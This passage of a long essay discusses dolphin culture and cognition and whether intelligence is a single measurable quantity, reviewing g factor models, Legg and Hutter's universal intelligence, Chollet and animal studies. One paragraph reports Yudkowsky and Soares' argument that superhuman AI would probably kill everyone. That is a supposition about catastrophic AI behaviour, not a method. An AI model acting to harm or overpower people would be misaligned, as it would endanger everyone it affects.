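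These simulations show that the process is possible, but not that it happened. Muthukrishna and colleagues assume that bigger brains hold more knowledge and that more knowledge helps. They find correlations similar to those in real primates, such as between brain size and group size, but other explanations predict some of the same correlations.

The explanations based on hands and on culture can also fit together. Muthukrishna and colleagues let *λ* stand for anything that affects how much knowledge helps an animal to survive, which would surely include hands. A dolphin that understood how to crack open a clam with a stone would gain little from that knowledge if it could not swing the stone. The lack of hands could therefore have kept *λ* too low for the loop to start, in which case the two explanations describe different parts of the same process.

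### Why whale culture seems not to accumulate

Whales and dolphins have plenty of culture in the ordinary sense of behaviour learned from each other. Killer whale groups have their own dialects and hunting methods. Sperm whales belong to clans with distinctive patterns of clicks. Cantor, Shoemaker and colleagues (2015) argue in *Multilevel animal societies can emerge from cultural transmission* that learning from others can create such divisions. Some humpback whales smack the water with their tails to herd fish. Over 26 years this habit spread from one or two whales to 241 of 653 known individuals, mostly between whales that spent time together, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*.

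Apes have similar traditions. Hobaiter, Poisot and colleagues (2014), in *Social Network Analysis Shows Direct Evidence for Social Transmission of Tool Use*, traced how chimpanzees in one community learned from each other to soak up water with moss. In both cases the habit spread, but nobody has seen an animal improve on it. Humpback song comes closest to an exception, since males copy and alter each other's songs. But new songs tend to replace old ones, so the changes do not accumulate into a song that no single whale could have composed.

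Poor copying may not be the main problem. *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* reports that captive dolphins copy both sounds and actions, which no other mammal except humans seems to do. They can imitate animals with very different bodies, including after a delay. It is much harder to tell how often wild dolphins learn by copying, because a calf may pick up a habit just by being in the same place as its mother.

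In 83 per cent of the surveys in which Mann and colleagues saw a dolphin wearing a sponge, it was alone or in a mother–calf pair, and another sponge carrier was present in only 13 per cent. This suggests that a calf can learn its mother's method but has little chance to compare it with anyone else's. In Henrich's model, population size makes no difference under those conditions. Even if all 54 sponge carriers copied the best one, 0.58 + ln *N* would be only about 4.6, compared with 8.9 for the Tasmanians, so the dolphins could improve only much easier skills than the Tasmanians could.

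This explanation fits sponging better than it fits whales in general. Killer whales are highly social, and the kelp habit seems to run through the whole southern resident population. That population is down to 73 animals, but others have been far larger, and humpbacks learn songs across entire oceans. Whale traditions may also have improved without anyone noticing. Scientists have studied the southern residents for 50 years and saw them using kelp only recently, once they had better cameras. Fifty years is also only about two killer whale generations, a short time to see anything accumulate.

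The philosopher Rachell Powell sees culture, rather than cleverness, as the main difference between humans and dolphins. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), she argues that complex minds evolved several times in separate lineages, whereas a culture that keeps building on itself arose only once. If she is right, dolphins may have much of what an individual human mind has, but lack the inherited culture that makes it so powerful. The evidence of Burke and Wills supports her view of humans. But it remains unclear how clever an individual dolphin is, so cleverness could still explain some of the difference. A full explanation would also have to show why dolphins' culture did not accumulate.

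### What water rules out

Living in water may be part of the reason dolphins have not developed technology. Fire cannot burn underwater, so a sea animal cannot cook, fire pots or smelt metal, whatever its brain or hands are like. But the lack of fire explains the absence of later technology better than the absence of any technology at all. Human ancestors were making stone tools more than 2.5 million years ago, while the oldest widely accepted traces of controlled fire are about a million years old. Fire cannot have been necessary for those first tools, and much of the growth of the human brain may have happened before our ancestors controlled it.

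It may matter more that objects are hard to keep in water. Heldstab and colleagues note that a tool dropped on the ground stays there, while one dropped from a tree tends to be lost. They offer this as one reason why primates on the ground handle objects in more complex ways. Other animals can also learn from an abandoned tool. A chimpanzee that finds a nut, a stone and some broken shells can see most of what cracking nuts involves. In open water, a dropped object sinks or drifts away. Kelp rots and bubbles vanish in seconds, so a young whale has to be present while others use them.

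The sea floor is an exception, since stones and shells last there as well as on land. Dolphins that carry sponges leave them on the bottom and find them again. But dolphins have to come up for air, and their dives while sponging last only about a minute and a half on average. Shaping a stone takes much longer, and a dolphin would have to hold its place in the water while it worked. An octopus can stay on the bottom, but it has no other octopus to teach it how to make tools.

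Water also has some advantages. Sound travels far in it, so whales can learn from others they cannot see, and it supports part of the weight of heavy objects. People accumulated a great deal of knowledge for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented writing, so durable records do not seem to be essential. But these people inherited tools, shelters and paths from earlier generations, while a dolphin inherits little except the sea and the behavior it learns from its companions.

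## What it would mean for intelligence to be one quantity

Anyone who asks how clever a dolphin is compared with a person assumes that both have some amount of the same thing. People who call intelligence one quantity can mean at least three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Reading | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical summary | One number per individual captures much of the difference in scores on many tests | Give many individuals many tests and see whether scores rise and fall together |
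| Single cause | One property of the mind or brain produces those differences | Change the supposed cause and see whether every score changes |
| Definition | A formula turns performance on all tasks into one score | See whether every reasonable version of the formula ranks minds in the same order |

### A general factor from three tests

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in the early 1900s and named the common element the general factor, or *g*. Researchers extract it with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden dimensions that could account for the correlations among many scores.

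Suppose many people take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, using only weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the three weights are equal, at 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is

(1/3) × (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) = 2.

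This number is the first eigenvalue of the correlation table, and the weighted sum is the first component. It accounts for 67 per cent of the total variance. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.5 each. If the tests had been uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the first component would account for only 33 per cent.

This calculation is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Factor analysis models only the variance that the tests share. Here, a single factor that correlates at about 0.71 with each test fully explains their correlations of 0.5, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. That factor accounts for 50 per cent of the total variance. The percentage also changes with the number of tests. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 55 per cent of the variance instead of 67. A published percentage therefore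 depends on the method and the set of tests as well as on the people tested.

A general factor, *g*, doesn't exclude separate abilities. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe a popular compromise, a hierarchy with *g* at the top and more specialised abilities below it. In this hierarchy, someone may be good at most things and especially good at music.

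The factor describes differences within the group that took the tests. It has no natural zero and does not show how high anyone could score. It may also mean nothing outside that group. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could get a respectable IQ score using separate programs for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies, and be nearly useless at anything else.

### Other ways to get the same factor

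The correlations in the example don't show that *g* is a property of the brain, such as its speed or size, because at least two other explanations account for them exactly.

In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a model in which test scores correlate even though nobody has a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25. If all the abilities vary equally and count equally, the two tests correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. A person's total over the 100 abilities summarizes them well but doesn't cause anything.

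In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities that start out unrelated help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary helps a child learn to reason, and better reasoning helps the child learn words. In a simplified version with three abilities, each ability's final level is its starting value plus a fifth of the combined final level of the other two. A child with starting values of 6, 0 and 0 ends up with about 6.7, 1.7 and 1.7. If the starting values are unrelated and vary equally across children, the correlation between any two final levels is exactly 0.5.

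The correlations are the same in every case, so factor analysis can't show which explanation is right, but an experiment might. If there is a single cause, strengthening it would raise all three scores at once. In Thomson's model, improving one small ability would raise scores only on the tests that draw on it. Under mutualism, improving one ability would also improve the others, but by less and after a delay. In the example, raising the first starting value by 1 eventually raises the first ability by 1.1 and each of the others by 0.28.

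Chollet makes a similar point with physical fitness. If researchers tested people on running, swimming and throwing, the results would presumably all correlate, giving a general factor of fitness. This factor would depend on many things, including the lungs and muscles. It also wouldn't show that a fit person can handle any physical task, since even the fittest human would die at once on the surface of Venus.

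In the argument from dolphins, brain size is close to a single cause, so a bigger brain should improve every ability. If Thomson was right, a brain could instead grow mainly in the areas that process sound, without improving abilities that don't use those areas.

### One score by definition

A definition can make intelligence one quantity whatever its causes. Legg and Hutter collected the definitions that psychologists had given and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* then turns this into a formula,

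Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a very large class. The terms are as follows:

- *π* is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a process that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Any process whose probabilities a computer could calculate counts, provided the rewards never add up to more than 1.
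- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They also favor agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it does nothing useful outside chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked after each observation scores higher, because many environments have patterns simple enough for it to learn. A learner that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher still.

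In this framework the agent is only the rule for choosing actions. Legg and Hutter place no requirements on its sensors or limbs, because it interacts with the world only through signals. A dolphin's lack of hands would therefore count as a fact about its mind's environment, not about the mind itself. This helps separate intelligence from what a body allows, but it is hard to apply to a real animal, whose brain evolved to run one particular body.

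Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test difficult to build. Legg and Hutter didn't guess how well a human would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so they thought some learning programs might score higher.

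### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, one that rewards tracking moving objects by sound and one that rewards assembling objects from parts. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent B scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| Weight on sound | Weight on assembly | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.70 |

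A is more intelligent with the first set of weights, and B is with the second. Their totals are equal when tracking by sound has a weight of about 0.55. The scores don't show which weights are right.

Legg and Hutter's weights look less arbitrary because they come from program length, but program length depends on the programming language, and the choice of language can greatly change an agent's score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some language brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Eight years earlier, Legg and Hutter had thought the choice mattered little, because changing the language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for reasonable languages.

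One of their constructions uses an environment in which the first action decides everything: going left brings the maximum reward forever, and going right brings none. It gives this environment 0.999 of the total weight and shares the rest among all environments in the usual way. Every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. Cutting the usual weights to a thousandth is the same as making every program about 10 bits longer, which is a small change by the standards of the theory.

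Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They regard such rigged languages as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for picking out the natural ones. The theory shows what can happen with badly chosen weights, but it doesn't show that people's actual disagreements about weights would reverse every comparison. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a separate objection. It accepts judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the weights.

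If one mind is better than another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. But Leike and Hutter proved that no mind is better than another in every computable environment. If two agents ever act differently, we can construct an environment that rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. One mind can therefore be better than another at every task only if the list of tasks is limited. This is a mild restriction in practice, because people care about a limited list, but someone has to choose which tasks are on it.

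### What "no free lunch" rules out

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation lead to a similar conclusion. Chollet used the idea in a 2017 essay to argue against general intelligence. A small example from prediction shows why his argument goes too far.

There are eight possible sequences of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. Imagined as a test, a program sees the first two digits and has to predict the third. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so every prediction rule is right in four of the eight cases, which is no better than random guessing.

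This depends on counting all eight sequences equally. If 000 and 111 each turn up three times as often as any other sequence, a rule that predicts a repeat of the last digit is right 67 per cent of the time, and a rule that predicts a change is right 33 per cent. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet relied on regularities of this kind.

*Universal Intelligence* answers the theorems on these grounds, since its weights are not uniform. In his 2019 paper, Chollet agrees that a uniform distribution over every conceivable problem doesn't resemble the problems in our universe. He concludes only that a learner has to make assumptions about the world to learn from data. The theorems therefore rule out a method that is best whatever the world is like, but they don't settle how broad a method can be in the actual world or limit how well it can do.

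Chollet thinks that human intelligence is broad but still specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, a task that resembles the navigation our ancestors did. When asked to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. They handle shape puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

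### Efficiency instead of skill

Chollet's 2019 paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that a score based on performance measures the wrong thing, because a developer can raise a system's skill by supplying more data. For example, a program could store a good move for a huge number of situations in a video game, then look up the stored situation closest to the current one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but its ability to cope with anything unfamiliar would stay fixed and very low.

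Leaving out some terms, his measure for one task is

(how far the task goes beyond what the system already knew) / (built-in knowledge + experience),

averaged over a chosen range of tasks, with more valuable skills counting for more. Suppose two systems reach the same level at a game that is equally new to both, and each has 10 units of relevant built-in knowledge. If one needs 90 units of experience and the other 990, the first scores ten times as high. A system with modest skills could therefore be highly intelligent. This could be true of an animal whose body gives it little opportunity to acquire skills.

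The result is still one number, but it applies only to a given range of tasks. Chollet considers it entirely subjective whether one range is worth more than another. He rejects a single absolute scale for all minds and proposes measuring machines on tasks that matter to humans. This makes the choice of weights explicit, but someone still has to choose them.

Others doubt that efficiency is the whole of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficiency as one manifestation of a broader notion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzles may only measure skill at those puzzles. That criticism applies more to Chollet's tests than to his definition, which covers any range of tasks.

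### The case against a linear scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a line running from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter do. But they think the goals and environments are far too many and too varied to reduce to one number without arbitrary choices.

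They ask the reader to imagine sorting all mental tasks into types, giving each type a weight and calculating an overall score. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different figure. A real common cause could justify one set of weights, but they doubt that such a cause exists. Solving verbal puzzles takes a great deal of intelligence, and so does seeing where objects are in a cluttered room, as engineers found when they tried to build machines that could do it. It isn't clear that the two draw on the same ability. In humans, IQ scores may correlate with something broader, but a correlation within one species doesn't transfer to other kinds of mind.

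Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skills with failures that few humans would make. (Schwitzgebel credits the idea to Chilson, then his PhD student, in the 2023 blog post *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*.) Their main example is image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a program mislabel it completely. They cite experiments suggesting that the program responds consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, though critics have taken such mistakes as proof that it understands nothing. They add that humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. A single absurd mistake or brilliant result therefore shows little about a system's overall ability.

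This argument is persuasive against precise scores and against treating "human level" as a point on a line, but less persuasive against rough comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, and when nearly all the measures agree, the choice between them hardly matters. They also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as our minds are built differently from machines. That forecast about engineering may be right, but it doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions, because a system can have strangely uneven abilities and still be ahead on every task that people care about.

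### Many dimensions without a ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and they deny that this argument requires intelligence to be a single quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that it is not, that more hardware may not always produce smarter AI, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason why the bottlenecks should lie close to the human range. Animal intelligence isn't one number either, they write, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. In their view, AI hasn't reached the highest levels, however many dimensions it takes to describe them.

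Yudkowsky and Soares address the problem of weights in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, it may be impossible to say which is smarter. But if one is better at a single skill and the other at two thousand, it seems silly to insist that they are equally smart. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that the count depends on how one divides up skills, since two thousand skills might be slight variations on one. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't need an exact count, because their argument requires only that AI surpass humans at skills of great practical importance.

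Comparing humans with chimpanzees shows that two species can differ hugely in what they can do even if intelligence consists of many separate abilities. But much of the human lead seems to come from cumulative culture, so the comparison doesn't show that more computation would give AI a similar lead over humans.

The blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* compares intelligence with size, which is also poorly defined because a thing can be tall, heavy or wide. People have still built machines larger than themselves. Having many dimensions puts a ceiling on intelligence only with a further premise, such as that each ability has its own limit, or that abilities compete for a fixed budget, so that a gain in one means a loss in another. But enlarging the budget raises the limit it sets. For example, if a system divides its computation equally between two abilities,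 and each grows with the logarithm of its share, each doubling of the total computation raises both abilities by the same fixed amount.

A single scale can have a ceiling. Legg and Hutter's score, the most thorough attempt to make intelligence one number, can never exceed 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which always picks the action with the highest expected reward under the same weights, gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter proved that ordinary programs can come as close to its score as one likes. A long list of separate abilities need not have a ceiling. Nobody knows how far below AIXI's score humans are, and Chollet, who rejects the scale, sees no prior reason to think that human efficiency is an upper bound.

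## Whether animals share a general ability, and how dolphins score

Researchers look for a general ability in animals in two ways. Some give many members of one species a set of tests and check whether the same individuals do well on all of them. Others compare species and check whether the same ones consistently score higher. Either pattern can exist without the other. Suppose crows average 8 on each of two tests and pigeons average 3, but crows that do well on one test are no more likely than other crows to do well on the second. Crows are then better than pigeons on both tests, although there is no general factor among crows. The argument from dolphins compares species, but experiments on what causes a general factor need large numbers of one species that lives well in a laboratory, usually mice.

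### Within one species

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed studies of individual differences. The standard set of tests for mice has five tasks: learning to fear a signal, acting in time to avoid something unpleasant, getting through a maze, telling odours apart and finding the way in a pool of water. One factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with about 40 per cent in people.

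These percentages make the link between tasks look closer than it is. If five tasks all correlate at *r*, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4*r*)/5 of the variance. It therefore accounts for 20 per cent when the tasks are uncorrelated and 36 per cent when *r* is 0.2, although at that correlation a mouse's score on one task accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance in another. Chance correlations push the percentage up further in small samples, and most of the studies tested fewer than 60 mice.

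Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, pooled correlations from many species and found that they are weak on average. They warn that condensing many scores into one can produce spurious results if done incorrectly. By analysing one dataset without condensing it, they found genetic links between abilities that condensing would have hidden. Small studies of other animals also show weak links. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a paper on pheasants, cites three earlier studies that each compared 15 pairs of tasks. The correlation was below 0.25 for 6 pairs in one study, 8 in another and 12 in the third. Burkart and her co-authors acknowledge that animal studies tend to have too few subjects, too few kinds of task or both.

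Weak correlations can still come from a real common cause, and researchers can look for one in experiments on mice. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 29 mice in which training working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) raised the animals' scores on the general factor. Much of the gain came from better attention, and the gain was smaller when the training demanded less attention. Attention therefore seems to contribute to many of the tasks. It could be a single cause of the general factor, but the result also fits Thomson's model, in which tests correlate because they draw on some of the same small abilities.

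The evidence on brain size within a species is harder to interpret. In one sample of rats, those with heavier brains had higher scores on the general factor. But the brains differed in size because the researcher had exposed rats before birth to a chemical that stunts brain growth. The chemical may have damaged every ability at once, so the result doesn't show that enlarging a healthy brain would improve them all.

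Results from other species vary. In 30 rhesus macaques, one factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance across six tasks, while in 68 border collies the factor accounted for just 17 per cent. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, found a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, but tested only 22. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, chose pigeons because researchers often give them much the same tasks as they give people and monkeys.

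A factor that appears in two species may not be the same thing in both. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals' scores depend more on simple learning by association, whereas people are more likely to look for a rule. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats the common factor it reports in dogs as only a statistical construct until further tests show what it measures.

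Chimpanzees are the most puzzling case. Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed 15 tasks in 106 chimpanzees and found two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks. William Hopkins and colleagues then gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from nearly the same set and found a general factor. They estimated that genetic differences explained about half of the variation in it, and the results held when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Herrmann's group had also found no general factor in 105 two-year-old children. Psychologists find one so reliably in people that the children's result suggests a problem with the tasks or the analysis, or that two-year-olds are too young to show one. The group's failure to find a general factor in chimpanzees is therefore only weak evidence that they lack one.

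### Children and apes on the same tasks

The children and chimpanzees came from the larger comparison that Henrich cites as evidence for the importance of culture. Herrmann and colleagues published it in 2007, and it also included 32 orangutans. Some of its 16 tasks concerned the physical world. Others were social, such as learning from a demonstration, following a pointing gesture and working out what someone intends. Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did much better than the chimpanzees and orangutans.

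The children did at least as well as the chimpanzees on both kinds of task, so they rank at least as high however anyone weights the two. Their lead is zero if only the physical tasks count and large if only the social ones do. More of some general ability can't easily explain that lead, because it should have helped the children with the physical tasks as well. They seem to have had a particular advantage in learning from other people and communicating with them.

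The social tasks may also have favoured the children. They tested how well children and apes learned from humans and communicated with them, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The same problem affects any test in which a person instructs a dolphin.

Other studies that tested individuals from several species on the same tasks have also mostly failed to find a general factor. In *A Modular Mind*, Amici and colleagues (2012) tested 99 animals from seven primate species using 17 tasks and found no good evidence for a general factor, either among individuals or among species. They also cite a comparison of long-tailed macaques and olive baboons in which the two species differed only on particular kinds of task.

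### Which species come out ahead

The case for a general difference between species depends on pooling many more experiments. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, collected published tests of nine kinds on 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species). In one kind, an animal had to slide food off a bent wire. In another, it could pull only one of several crossing strings, so it first had to work out which was tied to the food. Others tested memory for a hiding place, or the ability to pick the odd one out of three objects.

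Deaner and his co-authors ranked the genera separately on each of 30 versions of these tests, and then fitted a model in which

performance = general ability of the genus + its special aptitude for that kind of test + error.

With one general score for each genus, the model correctly predicted the order in 194 of 229 comparisons, or 85 per cent. Adding the special aptitudes did not change that number. Great apes had the highest scores as a group.

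The 85 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well the scores predict results, because the scores come from the same comparisons that they predict. Some of the data are also very limited. Orangutans came first of 12 genera on one memory test because a single orangutan did well. Baboons came second on that test and last of ten on one of the string tests. The analysis included no social tasks, the kind on which the children beat the apes in Herrmann's comparison.

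Deaner and colleagues took more care than earlier reviewers to account for differences in motivation and anatomy. They left squirrel monkeys out of a wire test because most did not try to solve it. They also chose primates because most rely heavily on sight and handle objects well, so the same test is reasonably fair to all of them. That choice strengthens the comparison among primates but makes it hard to extend to dolphins.

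Deaner, Isler and colleagues (2007), in *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability*, compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted the scores. Whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted them well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. In Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, Deaner warns against taking this too literally. He thinks some correction for body size is probably necessary, since men generally have larger brains than women but no consistent advantage in IQ, and elephants and whales have larger brains than people. He also says that he and his colleagues had too few species to settle the question.

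Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) studied primate behaviour outside laboratory tests. For 62 species, they counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or enclosed food). One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variance. With five measures, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56, much stronger than the correlations usually found between tasks within a species. Species with larger brains scored higher, and the scores agreed with those from Deaner's laboratory tests.

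Published reports are an uneven record, though. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* notes that three genera (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins) account for 96 per cent of the recorded cases of primate tool use. These genera remain far above average even after a correction for research effort, but a factor that depends heavily on them may reveal little about other primates. The measures also overlap. A chimpanzee that fishes termites out of a mound with a stick is both using a tool and foraging extractively. Still, laboratory tests and field reports have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

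Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) ran their own tests on 567 animals from 36 species, including species other than primates. In one task, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. It failed if it searched the old place first. In the other task, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then saw food inside a transparent one. It failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. Absolute brain volume best predicted success, while the size of a species' social groups predicted it poorly.

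Two tasks that both require an animal to hold back an impulse can't show a general ability. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, doubts that these tasks explain even how self-control evolved. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the task with the moved food, and brain size predicted success on it only among them. That analysis included just three species of birds and six of lemurs and their relatives, so the lack of a significant result for those groups means little.

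Studies of birds have done more to weaken the link with brain size. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, tested three members of the crow family on the cylinder task. The birds did about as well as great apes, whose brains are many times larger. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, points out that larger-brained birds still did better than smaller-brained ones. Brain size may therefore predict performance among animals with similar kinds of brain, but not between groups that separated long ago. One possible reason is that birds' brains are much more densely packed with neurons than mammals' brains. Dolphins and primates last shared an ancestor more than 95 million years ago, so a line fitted to primates is a poor guide to what a dolphin's 1.6 kg brain can do.

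The cylinder task may be a poor measure of motor self-regulation in some species. Parrots do badly on it, although they can wait longer for a larger reward than most other animals can. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers whether the task itself explains their poor results. If the task can mislead in parrots, which have beaks and grasping feet, a version for dolphins, which have flippers, would need very careful design.

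None of these three comparisons included dolphins, nor did any of the studies of individual differences that Burkart's group lists. The evidence on dolphins comes from separate experiments, each usually with one or two animals.

### What dolphins have learned in captivity

The best-known dolphin experiments are those of Louis Herman, a psychologist who ran a laboratory in Honolulu. He and his colleagues taught one bottlenose dolphin an artificial language of sounds and another a language of arm gestures. In the gestural language, the signs for hoop, pipe and fetch, in that order, meant "take the pipe to the hoop", while pipe, hoop and fetch meant "take the hoop to the pipe". The dolphins carried out new combinations of familiar signs, so they weren't just recalling a response to each sentence. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition*, the defence by Marino's group against Manger,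 adds that the dolphins often worked out complicated or malformed sentences without explicit training on them. They also followed a trainer's gestures on a television screen without having to learn how.

These experiments tested only comprehension, because the dolphins had no way to make requests in the same language. Ronald Schusterman, who taught sea lions similar gestures in the 1980s, thought that the animals could succeed by using a few conditional rules about signs and their order, without anything like the grammar of a human language. His sea lions also followed sentences in which order mattered, though their brains are much smaller than a dolphin's.

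Dolphins stand out most in imitation. In one experiment, two dolphins floated side by side, separated by a partition that let them see each other but not the other's trainer. One trainer asked the first dolphin for either a specific action or one of its own choice. The second trainer then asked the other dolphin to copy that action or to do something else. Dolphins copied both familiar and new actions. They could also repeat their own last action on request, and when imitating a person they used the tail in place of a leg.

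Dolphins also copied artificial sounds. When researchers played electronic tones underwater, the dolphin's response often matched the tone closely. In two of the nine examples that Marino's group shows, the dolphin reproduced the pattern exactly an octave higher or lower, which implies that it had recognised the pattern as the same at a different pitch. Songbirds have not shown this ability in experiments. In the wild, bottlenose dolphins develop individual whistles that seem to work as identity labels.

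In 2001 Diana Reiss and Lori Marino published the first good evidence that dolphins recognise themselves in mirrors. They marked parts of two dolphins' bodies that the animals could not see directly, and also pretended to mark them, to rule out the feeling of being touched as an explanation. The dolphins went to a mirror and turned to expose the marked part. A chimpanzee in the same test touches the mark with a finger, which is easy to score, but researchers have to judge a dolphin's interest from how it positions itself and how long it spends at the mirror.

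In the experiment on uncertainty, a single dolphin heard a tone and had to press one paddle if it was high and another if it was lower. A third paddle let it skip the trial. The dolphin skipped mainly when the tones were hardest to tell apart, as people do in the same task. Marino's group takes this as evidence that dolphins are aware of what they know. But after often getting tones in the middle range wrong, the dolphin could also have learned to press the third paddle for them, much as it learned which paddles to press for the other tones. Later experimenters tried to rule out this explanation in monkeys by not letting them know the results of individual trials.

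### Whether dolphins are exceptional

When Manger proposed that whale brains grew to keep warm, he also claimed that there was no behavioural evidence of complex cognition in cetaceans. In a later review, he argued that other researchers had read too much into what they observed. Justin Gregg, a dolphin researcher who wrote *Are Dolphins Really Smart?* (2013), accepts that dolphins do many impressive things, but argues that other animals do most of them too and that there is no good evidence for a dolphin language comparable to ours. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün has also questioned whether dolphin cognition is special, comparing it with that of other animals such as birds.

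The laboratory results are hard to reconcile with Manger's claim. A dolphin that responds correctly to a new sentence, and does something different when two of the signs change places, is showing complex cognition by any ordinary standard. Even if Schusterman is right about the rules involved, the dolphin has to hold several signs in memory and combine them. Herman, Reiss and others who ran the experiments also helped write the defence, so they have an obvious interest in the outcome. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but few independent groups have been able to repeat them, because hardly anyone has access to dolphins and the years needed to train them.

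*Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* is less effective against Gregg and Güntürkün's arguments. It describes mirror self-recognition as a rare ability, previously found in great apes, humans and elephants. A year later, Güntürkün and two colleagues reported that magpies, whose brains weigh only a few grams, also passed the mirror test. Other researchers have since reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, passed a version of it. Monkeys, like dolphins, skip difficult trials. The paper's claim about imitation has held up best, since few if any other animals copy both sounds and actions as freely as dolphins do.

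Similar results don't prove equal ability, however. The mirror test is essentially pass or fail, so a magpie and a dolphin that both pass could still differ greatly in everything else. But the comparison does mean we can't infer a rare mind from a large brain. If a brain of a few grams is enough to pass, a dolphin's success doesn't show what the other 1.6 kg is for. Finding out would take tests hard enough that dolphins and crows both fail some of them.

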